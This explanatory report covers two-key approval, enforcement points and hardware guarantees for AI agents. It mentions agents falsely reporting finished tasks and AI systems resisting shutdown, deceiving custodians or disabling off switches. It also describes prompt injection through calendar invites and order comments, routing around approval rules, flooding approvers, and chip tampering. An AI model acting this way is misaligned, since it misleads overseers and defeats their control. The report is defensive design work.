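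A persuasive explanation from the agent should not change any of the answers. The agent must show that a backup exists whether it wants to save money or destroy evidence of a theft.

### Authority to act

The manager's request states a goal but not which records the agent may delete. *Authorization Architectures* calls for explicit delegation, a permission that specifies the operations, the data, the recipients of any output, the period, the purpose and how far the agent may pass the permission on. In this case, the permission might let the agent delete up to 2.5 million rows more than seven years old from the orders archive, between midnight and 4 a.m. on Sunday, without involving other agents. The keyholder compares the command itself with this permission. A command to empty the whole archive would fail this check, even if the agent described it as removing old orders.

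Most credentials show which software is making a request and what kinds of operation it may perform, but not which task it is doing or for whom, so a working password does not show that a particular action is authorised. The retailer's agent might hold an administrator's credential because nobody created a narrower one. The database would then accept the agent's command to delete this year's orders, even though no one had authorised the deletion.

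Authority should also narrow as it passes from one agent to another. If the first agent asks a second one to find the old orders, the second needs to read the date column but not to delete anything. The review's rule is that no agent may pass on more authority than it received, but none of the three set-ups it assessed enforces this. In Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for running agents on Amazon's cloud, one agent calls another under permissions attached to its role, and the second agent does not receive a narrower version of what the user delegated. This assessment comes from Amazon's documentation, not from tests of a running system.

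The manager may not have the authority she is trying to give. If the finance department owns the order records and needs some of them for a tax audit, her permission does not cover those. This is one reason a broad permission given at the start of a task is weak evidence that a particular deletion is authorized. *Authorization Architectures* recommends that the owner approve each deletion, payment, external message, permission change and software release again just before the agent acts. Low-risk reading can go ahead without a second approval if the agent's credential is narrow and the reading is logged.

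### The confused deputy

An attacker who lacks authority can sometimes trick a program that has it into misusing it. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem. For example, a thief might leave a note asking an office assistant who holds the key to the safe to bring its contents to reception. The assistant thinks the manager wrote the note and obeys. The assistant is honest and the key is genuine, so checking the assistant's character and the key would not have prevented the theft.

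AI agents are especially vulnerable because their instructions and the material they work on both reach them as text. In an example from *Authorization Architectures*, a user asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings. One invitation contains a sentence asking for the user's salary information to be sent to an outside address. The assistant tries to look up the salary and email it. A well-designed system refuses both actions, because the user gave permission only to read the calendar and an invitation has no authority to issue instructions. The system does not need to recognise the sentence as an attack, so this defence is sturdier than a filter for suspicious text, which an attacker can try to get past by rewording the request.

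The same could happen to the retailer. A customer's old order might contain a delivery comment that looks like a system message instructing the agent to clear the refunds table as well. The agent's written permission covers only the orders archive, but its administrator credential also works on the refunds table, so the control keyholder refuses approval.

A subtler comment could succeed. An instruction to delete one customer's orders first would stay within the agent's permission, and that customer's records would be gone before anyone noticed a problem. Narrow permissions limit what an attacker can do but don't prevent every misuse. Another safeguard in the review is to label each piece of text with its source and, once an agent has read something untrusted, suspend its power to change things until someone authorises the change. A simpler option for the retailer is to keep customers' comments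 from the agent altogether, since it needs only the order dates.

A more thorough remedy, known as the object-capability approach, gives an agent no general credentials, only references to the particular things it may act on. An agent that has only a reference to the orders archive cannot access the refunds table, whatever it reads. The review found no agent framework that applies this approach from end to end.

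### How far the effects could spread

Databases often link records, so deleting an order may automatically delete its invoice and any refund. The retailer's fraud team may also rely on old orders to recognise repeat offenders. The keyholder can ask for the deletion to be rehearsed on a copy of the database, with a count of the rows removed from each table. If the agent asked to delete 2.1 million records and the rehearsal removes 5 million, the keyholder should refuse until someone explains the difference. A rehearsal can still miss a link to an outside system, so the permission also needs a hard cap.

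Harm can also build up over several actions that are each acceptable. An agent with permission to read a sensitive file and send email can leak the file by doing both. *Authorization Architectures* therefore calls for limits on what an agent does with all its permissions over a whole task. This is the least developed of the paper's seven requirements. None of the ten families of security mechanism examined in the review offers more than partial coverage.

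The review discusses information here, but deletions can combine in the same way. Suppose the retailer's agent also has standing permission to clear out old backups. Deleting either the records or the backups does little or no harm while the other exists, so a keyholder who examines each request separately could approve both. To avoid this, the keyholder needs a history of the agent's past actions from a source that the agent cannot edit.

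*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a milder case, in which an AI secretary forwards an unpublished manuscript to half a dozen of a researcher's correspondents. It has a good reason each time, but together the messages spread confidential work far more widely than the researcher would accept. A weekly limit on forwarding unpublished documents would be crude, but the keyholder could apply it without judging the reason for each message.

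### Undoing and interrupting an action

Before relying on a backup, the control keyholder should find out whether anyone has successfully restored data from it and whether the agent can delete it. It's often better to change the action so that it can be undone for a while. For example, the database could hide the old orders for 30 days and erase them only if nobody objects. The company would start saving on storage a month later, but during that time it could correct a mistake in minutes.

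Some deletions have to be permanent. If a customer has a legal right to have personal data erased, keeping a hidden copy would defeat the purpose. The keyholder cannot require that such a deletion be reversible, and should instead require an exact list of the records and a fresh approval from their owner. Even when data can be restored, restoring it does not undo what people did while it was missing. If the finance department files a tax return based on incomplete records, it will have to correct the return separately.

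The usefulness of an interruption depends on how fast the work runs. Suppose the database deletes the orders in batches of 10,000, one batch every five seconds, so the whole job takes 17.5 minutes. An administrator who spots a problem and needs two minutes to stop it will lose another 240,000 records. This may be acceptable if there is a tested backup. If the agent deleted everything in a single command, the administrator might have no chance to intervene.

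The stop must also work without the agent's cooperation, so *Authorization Architectures* has a component independent of the agent block calls. An expiry time on the credential is a poor substitute. If the manager cancels the job after 46 steps, a credential that lasts until 4 a.m. still works at step 47. Revocation also has to reach any other agents working on the task and any calls already waiting to run, which the review lists as an unresolved problem.

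Stopping can itself do damage, for example by leaving invoices that refer to deleted orders. The keyholder should therefore ask what condition the database will be in after each batch. After a stop, someone has to inspect the database rather than rely on the agent's message that it has stopped deleting records. Baum and colleagues cite a study of live agents, by Shapira and co-workers, in which some agents reported that they had finished a task when the state of the system showed that they had not.

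### Internal and external containment

Baum and colleagues focus mainly on oversight that people exercise before an agent acts, by writing down its purposes, the limits of its authority, the considerations it should weigh and when it must hand control back to a person. They describe three kinds of mechanism that can hold an agent to such a document. Alignment shapes the agent's dispositions. Internal containment restricts the agent within its own decision-making software, using mechanisms such as a gate that blocks certain tool calls or a module that handles rules separately from planning. External containment restricts the agent from outside, using mechanisms such as an operating-system sandbox, limits on network access or a monitor that halts the agent and calls a person.

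For the retailer, internal containment might be a gate in the agent's software that disables the delete tool unless the request includes an approved job number. External containment might be a database account that can delete rows only from the orders archive. Both are supposed to work regardless of the agent's goals. But if an attacker or the agent itself alters the agent's software, the gate may stop working while the limits on the database account remain.

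External containment has a weakness too, because it usually has less information. The agent's software can record that the suggestion to clear the refunds table came from a customer's comment, but the database receives only a command from a valid account. *Authorization Architectures* describes this as a general trade-off, in which checks closer to the data are harder to bypass but have less context about the task than checks closer to the model. The control keyholder should look for both kinds of check and give external containment more weight, since it depends less on the agent's software working as intended.

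Baum and colleagues also argue that containment is inadequate unless the people responsible can express the agent's limits properly, check its conduct against them and revise them quickly. If current technology does not allow this for a high-risk agent, they say the company should postpone using it instead of lowering the standard. They admit that the record of agents already in use is sobering. A control keyholder who accepts their position can refuse approval without having to propose a safer alternative.

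### Corrigibility after approval

The keyholder approves a system as it is on a particular day. If the system later disables its off switch or persuades the administrator not to use it, the approval is worthless. The control key is therefore useful only while the system remains corrigible. External containment should hold even if the system stops being corrigible, but a corrigible agent has no reason to look for gaps in it, while a capable agent that wants to escape its limits can keep looking for as long as it runs.

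*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) builds on five criteria for corrigibility that Nate Soares and colleagues proposed in 2015. A corrigible agent shuts down when people ask, does not stop them from asking, does not try to cause its own shutdown, ensures that any agents it creates also obey shutdown commands, and otherwise does its job.

These criteria are hard to combine with ordinary goal-seeking. An agent that maximises one running total of reward earns nothing after a shutdown, so it prefers to keep running whenever it expects to earn something. Nayebi proves that no single reward of this kind can meet all five criteria throughout a class of environments that contain a shutdown action, a way for the agent to tamper with its reward, and disasters that are mistakenly rewarded as good.

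He replaces the single reward with five objectives in order of priority:

1. Wait for a person's decision before acting.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid side effects that close off future options.
5. Do the task well.

The agent maximises a weighted sum of its scores on these objectives, with weights α₁ to α₅. In the basic version, the agent can act at once after disabling the switch, wait for a person to say yes or no, or shut itself down. Waiting scores +1 on the first objective and either alternative scores −1, so acting at once costs the agent 2α₁. Waiting leaves the switch alone, so the agent cannot gain on the second objective by acting. On the other three, the largest possible difference is 2α₃ + α₄ + 2Bα₅, where B is the limit on how good or bad the task's outcome can be. The agent will therefore wait if

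2α₁ > 2α₃ + α₄ + 2Bα₅

With invented weights of 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1, and with B set to 1, the agent loses 20 points by deleting the records without waiting and can gain at most 12 + 5 + 2 = 19, so it waits. This result depends on the limit B. If the agent could value the storage savings at 1,000, these weights would no longer guarantee that it waits. Nayebi needs similar gaps between the lower weights to ensure truthfulness and caution.

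Real systems would have to learn the objectives and would learn them imperfectly. For a single decision, Nayebi shows that

P(failure) ≤ C × (planning error + 4 × model error)

Failure here means that the agent lies, causes side effects or does not wait. C depends on the gaps between the weights. With the weights above, C is 3.2 if the fourth objective scores every harmful side effect at −0.5 or worse. If both errors were 0.002, the probability of failure would be at most 3.2%. However, the model error in this formula is the largest error in any possible situation, which no set of tests can measure directly. Nayebi's result for agents that act over many rounds uses an average error instead, but he acknowledges that developers would still need training data that covered the situations that matter.

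Nayebi proves that corrigibility and benefit are logically independent. An agent can obey every shutdown command and still make things worse on average, and a helpful agent can resist shutdown. To show that his agent does no harm on average, he assumes a vigilant overseer, who refuses whenever the available evidence suggests that going ahead is worse than stopping. He also assumes that an immediate shutdown is harmless on average. This last assumption is plausible for the retailer, which can keep its old orders, but less so for a system that runs a hospital ventilator.

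Nayebi's guarantees apply to agents built in this way. He points out that common training methods for language models combine all their standards into one learned score, so a keyholder assessing such a model cannot rely on his theorem. He also proves that no procedure can determine, for every agent that someone may have tampered with, whether it will ever violate corrigibility. Checks over a limited period are feasible, which is a good reason for the control keyholder to approve a system for a fixed time and check it again after every software change.

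Even the five criteria may not capture everything people want. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) constructs agents that satisfy all five and a sixth, but it also describes a case in which an agent provably meets the criteria and is still less corrigible than its designers would like. The paper recommends such designs as an extra layer of safety, a kind of emergency stop for agents that learn. It would be sensible for a control keyholder to treat them the same way.

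### Aguirre's objection: speed and capability

In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that people should not build AI systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Superintelligent systems could run hundreds of times faster than people. At 200 times the original speed, the retailer's 17.5-minute deletion would take about five seconds. During the administrator's two-minute delay, a system could do work that would have taken nearly seven hours at the original speed.

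In another essay, *Why the superintelligent AI agents we are racing to create would absorb power, not grant it*, Aguirre compares a person in charge of superintelligent AI to a chief executive who operates much more slowly than her company. She can issue orders, but the situation will have changed by the time anyone receives them, and she has to rely on her staff's summaries of what is going on. Loyal staff would not solve this, so Aguirre thinks control would fail or become meaningless even if the AI were perfectly aligned.

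Speed alone is the easier half of the objection to answer, because people can set limits in advance, as the designers of Manheim and Homewood's fuel injector do. The retailer's database can cap deletions at 10,000 records every five seconds, however fast the agent sends commands, which gives the administrator her 17.5 minutes again. Baum and colleagues would specify conditions for handing control back to a person, such as an unfamiliar situation or unusually high stakes, and these can also pause a fast system before it does something serious.

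Greater capability is a bigger problem, because limits set in advance cover only what somebody thought to limit. Carlsmith worries about strategies that people cannot foresee or recognise, and a system might use one to reach a forbidden result through permitted steps. Slowing the system down would give people more time to examine its actions, but they might still not understand them.

In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre recommends restricting AI systems to "Tool AI", which lacks at least one of the three properties of autonomy, generality and high capability. An auction-bidding program is autonomous but neither general nor highly capable. AlphaGo, the program that beat leading players at the board game Go, is highly capable but narrow. Systems with two of the properties are more useful than those with one, but need much more careful management.

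To the extent that a tool acts on its own, Aguirre wants guarantees that limit what it can do. He defines a guarantee as a stated probability of failure with a reason to believe it. The strongest reason would be a mathematical proof, for example that a person can always shut the program down. Such proofs are possible today for short programs and simple properties. A control keyholder could use one without proving anything about the agent itself. The component that passes the agent's commands to the database can be short, and a proof could show that it never forwards a deletion after someone has revoked permission, although the proof would not show that the records were safe to delete.

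Tao (2025), in *The Decision Path to Control AI Risks Completely*, is more optimistic about controlling powerful systems. Tao argues that AI runs on chips and electricity that people supply, so people can keep control if they operate the power switches by hand and never connect them to a computer. This is a reasonable last resort, but cutting the power would not restore deleted records, and it works only if people decide to do it in time. Tao accepts that the number of users and the growing persuasiveness of AI make complete control extremely hard to enforce.

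Aguirre describes Tool AI, his own proposal, as only "probably" manageable. He also accepts that formally verified systems, expanded gradually and with extreme care, might make controlled superintelligence possible, though developers would have to reverse most of their current priorities. The control key therefore remains usable, despite the objection, for a system like the retailer's agent, whose abilities the keyholder can list. If nobody can list a system's abilities, the keyholder should refuse approval until its developers have made it narrower or less autonomous.

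It is uncertain how much people would lose by limiting systems this way. Aguirre thinks they would lose surprisingly little, because narrow systems already outperform people at particular tasks and can speed up science and medicine. But companies use agents largely because agents can work unattended, and Baum and colleagues observe that approving each action would remove that advantage. The control keyholder will therefore be under pressure to accept wide limits on the systems that most need to be restricted.

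## How two approvals are joined and enforced

A two-key rule works only if the system cannot act without both approvals. If the retailer's agent has its own password for deleting orders, it can delete them whatever the keyholders decide. The rule therefore needs an enforcement point, a component that carries out an action only with valid approvals. For the retailer, this could be a small program that holds the only credential with permission to delete orders, so the agent has to request deletions from it.

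### The life of a request

Suppose that on Saturday afternoon the agent asks to delete the 2.1 million orders that are more than seven years old, starting at midnight. The request goes through seven steps, each of which guards against a particular failure:

1. The agent writes an exact proposal, with the full command, the database, the cut-off date, the maximum number of rows and the start time. If it asked only to "clean up old orders", someone could later stretch the approval to cover things that neither keyholder had considered.
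2. The enforcement point stores the proposal and computes its fingerprint, a short number that a mathematical function derives from the text. Changing one character produces a different fingerprint, so nobody can swap in another command unnoticed.
3. The enforcement point describes the stored command to each keyholder. If the agent wrote the description, it could make a dangerous command sound harmless.
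4. Each keyholder reviews the proposal without seeing the other's verdict. This prevents one from copying the other, or from taking less care because the other has already approved.
5. Each keyholder who approves signs the fingerprint and an expiry time. This prevents the agent from inventing an approval and the keyholder from later denying one.
6. At midnight, the enforcement point checks that it has a valid signature from each key, that neither has expired, that nobody has used them before and that the command still matches the fingerprint. This stops old approvals from working again and catches any change since the review.
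7. The enforcement point runs the command and logs the proposal, the signatures and the result. Without a log, nobody could trace a mistake to its source.

A digital signature uses a pair of related numbers. The keyholder keeps one secret and signs with it, and anyone can use the other to check who signed and what they signed. Cryptographers also call these numbers keys, but in this report an alignment key or a control key is an approval, which may need several people's signatures.

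*Approve What, Exactly?* (Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) tested this kind of approval with a single approver. A gateway that the agent cannot reach shows the stored command on the approver's phone. The phone signs the fingerprint, and the gateway runs only the stored command. In 27,108 scripted trials and 609 pairs of attacks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for tool-using agents, the design stopped substituted commands, reused approvals, and approvals extended beyond their original scope. Approvals that were not tied to an exact command let all three through every time.

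The phone itself had no measurable benefit over a trusted confirmation screen on the same computer. The design was also much weaker against flooding, in which an attacker sends so many requests that the approver eventually accepts a bad one. These attacks succeeded 45% to 60% of the time against a simulated human approver. The retailer could limit the number of requests per hour, but a signature can't show how carefully the keyholder read the request.

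*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends showing the keyholder the operation, the data involved, the permission it relies on and the sources that influenced the agent, along with options to narrow or edit the request. If the sources included a customer's delivery comment, for example, the keyholder would have a reason to look more closely.

### When the command stays the same but its effects change

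A fingerprint covers the text of a command but not the state of the database. Suppose that on Saturday evening the finance department loads more old orders into the archive for an audit. The command and both signatures are still valid at midnight, but the command would now delete those orders too.

*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a system that saves a snapshot of the whole request and resumes from it after approval, so the request cannot change while the agent works on other tasks. But a long wait gives the data more time to change. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) describes software that estimates an action's effect just before running it and refuses if that effect is inconsistent with a certificate recording what the agent may do. The retailer could combine the two methods by repeating its rehearsal just before midnight and running the stored command only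 if the count has not changed.

An approval should also work only once. In *Agenra* (2026), a language for controlling what agents may do, a reviewer can approve sending a particular message to a particular person. The software uses up the approval before it sends the message, and sending the same text again as a new item requires another approval. If the program crashes halfway, someone has to approve the message again. This is inconvenient, but much safer than letting a restarted program pay an invoice twice.

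### Deciding which actions need approval

An agent may be able to reach a forbidden result by a route the rule does not cover. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a company that requires approval for emails to outsiders. The agent instead adds an outsider to a meeting, and the calendar sends that person an invitation. The paper's solution is to require approval for the capability to send information outside the company, whichever tool the agent uses. This works only if somebody has correctly listed the tools that have that capability, including easily forgotten ones such as calendars.

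An agent might also avoid an approval requirement by asking another agent to do the work. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) prevents this with the rule that if any agent in a chain needs approval for an action, the whole chain needs it.

Neither rule helps with actions the company allows without approval. Pollishetty and Cargill list this among the limits of their design. They also examined ten systems for running agents and concluded that none produces an approval record that an outsider could verify. A company that wants to prove to a regulator that both keyholders approved an action would probably have to build its own way of producing such a record.

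### Signatures and shared secrets

The simplest way to join approvals is a multi-signature rule, under which several keyholders sign separately and the enforcement point counts the signatures. If any k of n keyholders are enough, this is called threshold approval. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a report on security devices for AI chips, includes a short program for it. The program computes the fingerprint of a proposed software update and checks each signature in turn. It skips signers who aren't on the authorised list and counts each signer only once, so that one signer can't supply every signature. It accepts the update once it has found k valid signatures.

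A two-key rule needs a separate list of approvers for each key and a separate count of approvals for each list. With a single list, the program could count the approvals but not determine whether any of the approvers had checked the limits.

Secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, splits one secret into n shares. Any k shares recover the secret, and fewer than k reveal nothing about it. For a two-of-three scheme, picture the secret as the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph. A trusted dealer draws a line with a random slope through that height and gives each keyholder another point on the line. If the secret is 5 and the slope is 3, the line is

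y = 5 + 3x

and the three shares are (1, 8), (2, 11) and (3, 14). The first two keyholders can work out that the slope is 11 − 8 = 3 and the secret is 8 − 3 = 5. The first keyholder alone knows only that the secret and the slope add up to 8. Real systems use the remainders after division by a large prime number, which makes every possible secret equally likely to someone with one share. For larger thresholds, the dealer replaces the line with a curve that k points determine, a polynomial of degree k − 1.

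In this scheme, the complete secret exists on one computer when the keyholders combine their shares, so whoever controls that computer could copy the secret and act alone from then on. Threshold signature schemes avoid this by letting each keyholder compute part of a signature without anyone rebuilding the secret, but the finished signature often doesn't show who took part. Separate signatures suit a two-key rule better, because the enforcement point has to verify that both keyholders have approved.

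The forum post *An AGI kill switch with defined security properties* proposes a way to stop an artificial general intelligence (AGI) by splitting a secret among custodians. The AI would work entirely on encrypted data, and m of n custodians would have to combine their shares of the secret before anyone could send it readable text or read its output. If the AI behaved badly, the custodians would destroy enough shares to make this communication impossible. With a threshold of three out of five, three custodians would have to destroy their shares, so stopping the AI would take as many people as using it. If all five shares were required, any one custodian could stop the AI, but losing a single share by accident would also end the project.

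The author admits that the encryption would need enormous computing power. One commenter on the post objected that a switch in the server room, with keys for several people, would do nearly the same job, and that the AI could still deceive or threaten the custodians. The author agreed that people were the weakest part but replied that encryption, unlike an ordinary switch, would stop a thief who copied the model from using it without the shares. The encryption thus protects against theft but does little against an AI that persuades its custodians that nothing is wrong.

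### Spare keyholders

When two approvals are required, work stops if either keyholder is unavailable. If each is reachable 99% of the time and their absences are unrelated, both are reachable 0.99 × 0.99 = 98.01% of the time. Over a year, the retailer would wait about 174 hours in total.

An obvious remedy is to add a third keyholder and accept any two signatures. The chance that at least two are reachable is

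3 × 0.99² × 0.01 + 0.99³ = 0.9997

or 99.97%, which reduces the waiting to less than three hours a year. But suppose the third keyholder is a second alignment reviewer. The two alignment reviewers can then approve the deletion together, and nobody has to check whether a backup exists. Even if the control keyholder refuses, they can outvote the refusal.

Each key should therefore have its own spare keyholders. The retailer might appoint two alignment reviewers and two control reviewers and require one signature from each pair. Each pair would then have a reviewer available 99.99% of the time, and both pairs would have one available 99.98% of the time.

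| Rule | Approval possible | Waiting per year | Approval possible without a control check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both of two keyholders | 98.01% | 174 hours | No |
| Any two of three, with two alignment reviewers | 99.97% | 2.6 hours | Yes |
| One of two in each key | 99.98% | 1.8 hours | No |
| Two of three in each key | 99.94% | 5.2 hours | No |

If either of two reviewers can sign for a key, it is tempting to ask the more lenient one. To counter this, the enforcement point can choose the reviewer at random or treat a refusal by either as final. Requiring approval from two of three reviewers for each key also helps, but it takes six reviewers across the two keys.

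These figures are too optimistic if the keyholders tend to be absent at the same time. Four reviewers who use the same login service are all unreachable when it fails, and a spare reviewer who works the same hours as the others cannot cover for them at night.

### Both to start, either to stop

A two-key rule should make it harder to start an action than to stop one, because a mistaken stop usually causes a delay, while a mistaken deletion may be permanent. Both keyholders must approve the deletion, but either should be able to cancel it before midnight or interrupt it afterwards. Restarting it requires both to approve again. The same two keyholders are both reachable to start the action 98.01% of the time, and at least one is reachable to stop it 99.99% of the time.

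Either keyholder can misuse the power to stop work, for example to win an unrelated argument. The retailer can discourage this by logging who stopped the work and why.

A stop command can fail to arrive, so the system should treat a missing approval as a refusal. In *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, the software denies an action if its certificate is missing, invalid or expired. However, it skips the certificate check when the system is in "legacy" mode or when the feature is off. The agent's ordinary permissions still apply, but anyone who can change either setting can remove the extra protection for every action.

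The same principle can apply while an action is running. The retailer's database deletes 10,000 orders every five seconds. Suppose both keyholders' software must renew permission every minute. If either keyholder objects, or an attacker cuts the connection, the deletion stops after at most another 120,000 orders. A shorter renewal period would reduce this loss but make a brief network fault more likely to interrupt legitimate work.

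*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) argues that the only reliable way to switch off an AI chip remotely is to give it permission that expires. The chip's owner controls what information reaches it and can therefore block an order to stop. But if the chip needs a new message to keep running after its permission expires, blocking messages makes it stop.

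### When the keyholders disagree

If one keyholder approves the deletion and the other refuses, the orders are not deleted. The agent can propose a different action, such as hiding the orders for 30 days, and the new proposal gets its own fingerprint and two new reviews. The enforcement point should limit the number of new proposals, since each one is another chance for a false approval.

The keyholders can compare their reasons once both have recorded a verdict. A manager should not be able to settle the matter by overruling one of them, because the manager would then hold that key. (Emergency bypasses, which nuclear command has also had to deal with, raise the same problem.)

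Deadlock is harder to handle when the keyholders have to keep renewing permission for something people depend on. Leaving old orders in a database is harmless, but shutting down a hospital system because two committees disagree may not be. The hospital system's keyholders need to agree beforehand on a restricted mode in which it keeps doing essential work and gains no new powers. The same problem arises internationally in proposals for controlling AI chips.

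### Buterin's weekly signatures

In *d/acc* (January 2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposes a way to pause AI development around the world. Industrial AI hardware would have a trusted chip that lets it keep running only if it receives a signature every week from each of three major international bodies. At least one of these bodies would have no military ties.

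Each set of signatures would work for every device, so the bodies could not permit one data centre to continue without permitting all the others. This would prevent any government from quietly exempting its own military. Buterin would not apply the requirement to consumer hardware. The aim would be to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two if AI began to look catastrophically dangerous.

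Buterin would start with legal liability for the harm that AI causes, and would turn to the hardware pause only if he became convinced that liability was too weak. He considers both measures imperfect stopgaps, because something that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years.

Under the scheme, silence counts as refusal, and any of the three bodies can stop everything. The scheme is a form of control key because the signatories decide whether AI computing should continue, without having to judge what any particular system is trying to do. The all-or-nothing design is fair, but the signatories can use it to deal with a problem at one data centre only if they are willing to stop all the others.

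Accidental shutdowns could also be a problem. If each body failed to sign in 1% of weeks, for unrelated reasons, the hardware would stop in about 3% of weeks, or one or two weeks a year. A grace period would prevent most of these shutdowns but would delay a deliberate pause by the length of the grace period.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are a more elaborate proposal. The researcher David "davidad" Dalrymple came up with the original idea, and ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned a three-part study that appeared in 2025. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, which would monitor the data going in and out. The guarantee processor could prove facts about the AI chip's work to outsiders without revealing the details. It could also enforce rules, such as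 a limit on the computing power used to train a model.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) explains how several states could share control of these rules. A fixed group of approvers, probably major states or blocs, would all have to sign any change. Each version of the rules would expire after, say, three months, and the chip would lock down if its owner had not installed a newer one. Requiring unanimity makes it hard for one government to use the rules against another, but it also lets the approver most willing to take risks limit how strict the rules can be.

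If the approvers could not agree on new rules, every chip could lock down. A state that had secretly found a way around the restrictions on its own chips could then disable everyone else's by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest letting a smaller number of approvers, such as a majority, extend the existing rules. Like the restricted mode for a hospital, this keeps the current limits in force during a disagreement without allowing anything new.

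The extension creates an opportunity to cheat. After all the approvers sign a stricter set of rules, some of them could secretly extend the old set for use in their own data centres. Chips running the old rules could not detect that stricter ones existed. One possible remedy is to keep each approver's signing secret inside a protected device that numbers every signature and will not produce conflicting ones. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to future research.

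They also consider threshold voting, which could prevent one state from blocking a rule that nearly everyone wanted, but a majority could use it to slow down the chips a rival depended on. They expect major states to insist on a veto. Another option is for expired chips to fall back on a permanent set of basic rights, such as running small models. Losing a vote would then be less harmful to a state, but a security flaw in the permanent rules that grant those rights would be very hard to repair.

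FlexHEGs could also require several governments to sign a particular training run before it starts. They would be well suited to enforcing such approvals but could not replace the alignment keyholder. As Petrie and colleagues note, a chip used to search software for weaknesses cannot detect whether the user intends to repair or exploit them. A person or another system would have to make that judgement and sign for it.

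FlexHEGs were still a research proposal when the study appeared. In *flexHEG*, a February 2025 talk, Dalrymple divided the task into six smaller problems and said that not all of them were completely solved. The study's goal of large-scale use by 2027 was ambitious. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* estimated that a major project could take two to four years even if the devices were easy to fit to existing hardware. If manufacturers had to build them into new chips, replacing the older chips in leading AI development could take about four to eight years. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, from the American think tank IFP, calls for a publicly funded research programme into such technology.

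### Tampering and side channels

An attacker who defeats the enforcement point does not need to deceive either keyholder. With physical access to a chip, the attacker could install unauthorised rules and disturb the chip's voltage exactly when it checks the signatures. On an unprotected chip, this can make the check succeed without valid approvals. The usual defence is to repeat important steps several times and look for inconsistent results. This makes the attack harder because the attacker has to disturb every repetition.

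An attacker might also steal the secrets that the chip uses to prove its identity. A side-channel attack infers them from clues such as power consumption or electromagnetic emissions. An attacker with special equipment may even be able to read signals on the chip's internal wiring. Dalrymple requires any flexHEG to be protected against electromagnetic, physical and cyber attacks. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes an enclosure with a fine electrical mesh in its walls. If someone cuts the mesh, sensors trigger a mechanism that erases the secrets and can permanently disable the AI chip. Another design derives a secret from the physical properties of the wall, so drilling through the wall destroys the secret.

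These defences would make an attack harder, but according to the report, states can probably still defeat the best enclosures now available. AI chips are also harder to enclose than the small security chips that banks use, because a single AI chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat and needs air or liquid cooling.

Supporters reply that breaking into one chip is much easier than secretly breaking into thousands. Inspectors can visit data centres, check seals and watch camera recordings. Aarne and Petrie suggest thoroughly testing a random one in every thousand finished devices to catch sabotage in the factory. If a manufacturer had compromised 1,000 devices, the chance of testing at least one would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Checks at other stages would raise the chance of discovery.

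If two blocs of countries distrust each other's factories, each could make its own guarantee processor to the same specification. The AI chip would work only while the two processors' outputs matched, so a hidden flaw in one would not be enough to break the rules. Both blocs would still have to trust the component that compares the outputs and the enclosure around it.

The argument from numbers is strongest for training, because a developer would have to compromise many chips to train a powerful model against the rules. It is much weaker for theft. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that an attacker may need to break into only one device to extract a finished model, which could then run on hardware that doesn't check signatures.

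## How much safety a second check adds

Even an enforcement point that works perfectly will carry out a harmful action if both keyholders approve it. How often both approve one depends on how accurate each check is, whether the two checks tend to fail on the same cases, and whether each keyholder can detect the harm at all.

### Two checks that look for the same harms

Suppose that both keyholders could in principle recognise any harmful action. Let a and c be their false-approval rates, the shares of harmful actions that each approves. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that both approve a harmful action is a × c. With rates of 5% each, that is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25%. A single check would let through 5%, so adding a second cuts the number of harmful actions approved by a factor of 20.

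This multiplication gives the wrong answer if the checks' errors are correlated, meaning that the checks tend to fail on the same cases. Statisticians measure this tendency with a correlation coefficient, r, which is 0 when the errors are unrelated. If the two checks are equally accurate, r is 1 when they always fail on the same cases.

To work out the effect of r, score each check 1 when it passes a harmful action and 0 when it stops one. The two sets of scores have averages of a and c, and variances of a(1 − a) and c(1 − c). Their covariance is the chance that both checks score 1, minus the ac that independence would give. Since r is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the variances,

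P(both approve) = ac + r√(a(1 − a)c(1 − c))

If each check misses 5% of harmful actions, the square root is 0.0475. With r at 0.3, the share of harmful actions that both checks approve is 0.0025 + 0.3 × 0.0475 = 0.01675, or about 1.7%. If one keyholder misses a harmful action, the other has a 33.5% chance of missing it too.

| Correlation r | Harmful actions approved by both | Improvement over one check |
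|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 20 times |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 7 times |
| 0.3 | 1.7% | 3 times |
| 0.6 | 3.1% | 1.6 times |
| 1 | 5% | None |

Very accurate checks are the most sensitive to correlation. If each check misses one harmful action in a thousand, two independent checks would both miss about one in a million. With a correlation of only r = 0.05, they would both miss about 51 in a million.

A second check can be useless even when the correlation r between the two checks' misses is modest. Suppose one check misses 1% of harmful actions and the second misses 10%, including everything the first misses. The second check then adds no protection, yet r is only 0.30, the highest value these two error rates allow. Anyone who reports a correlation should therefore report the error rates too.

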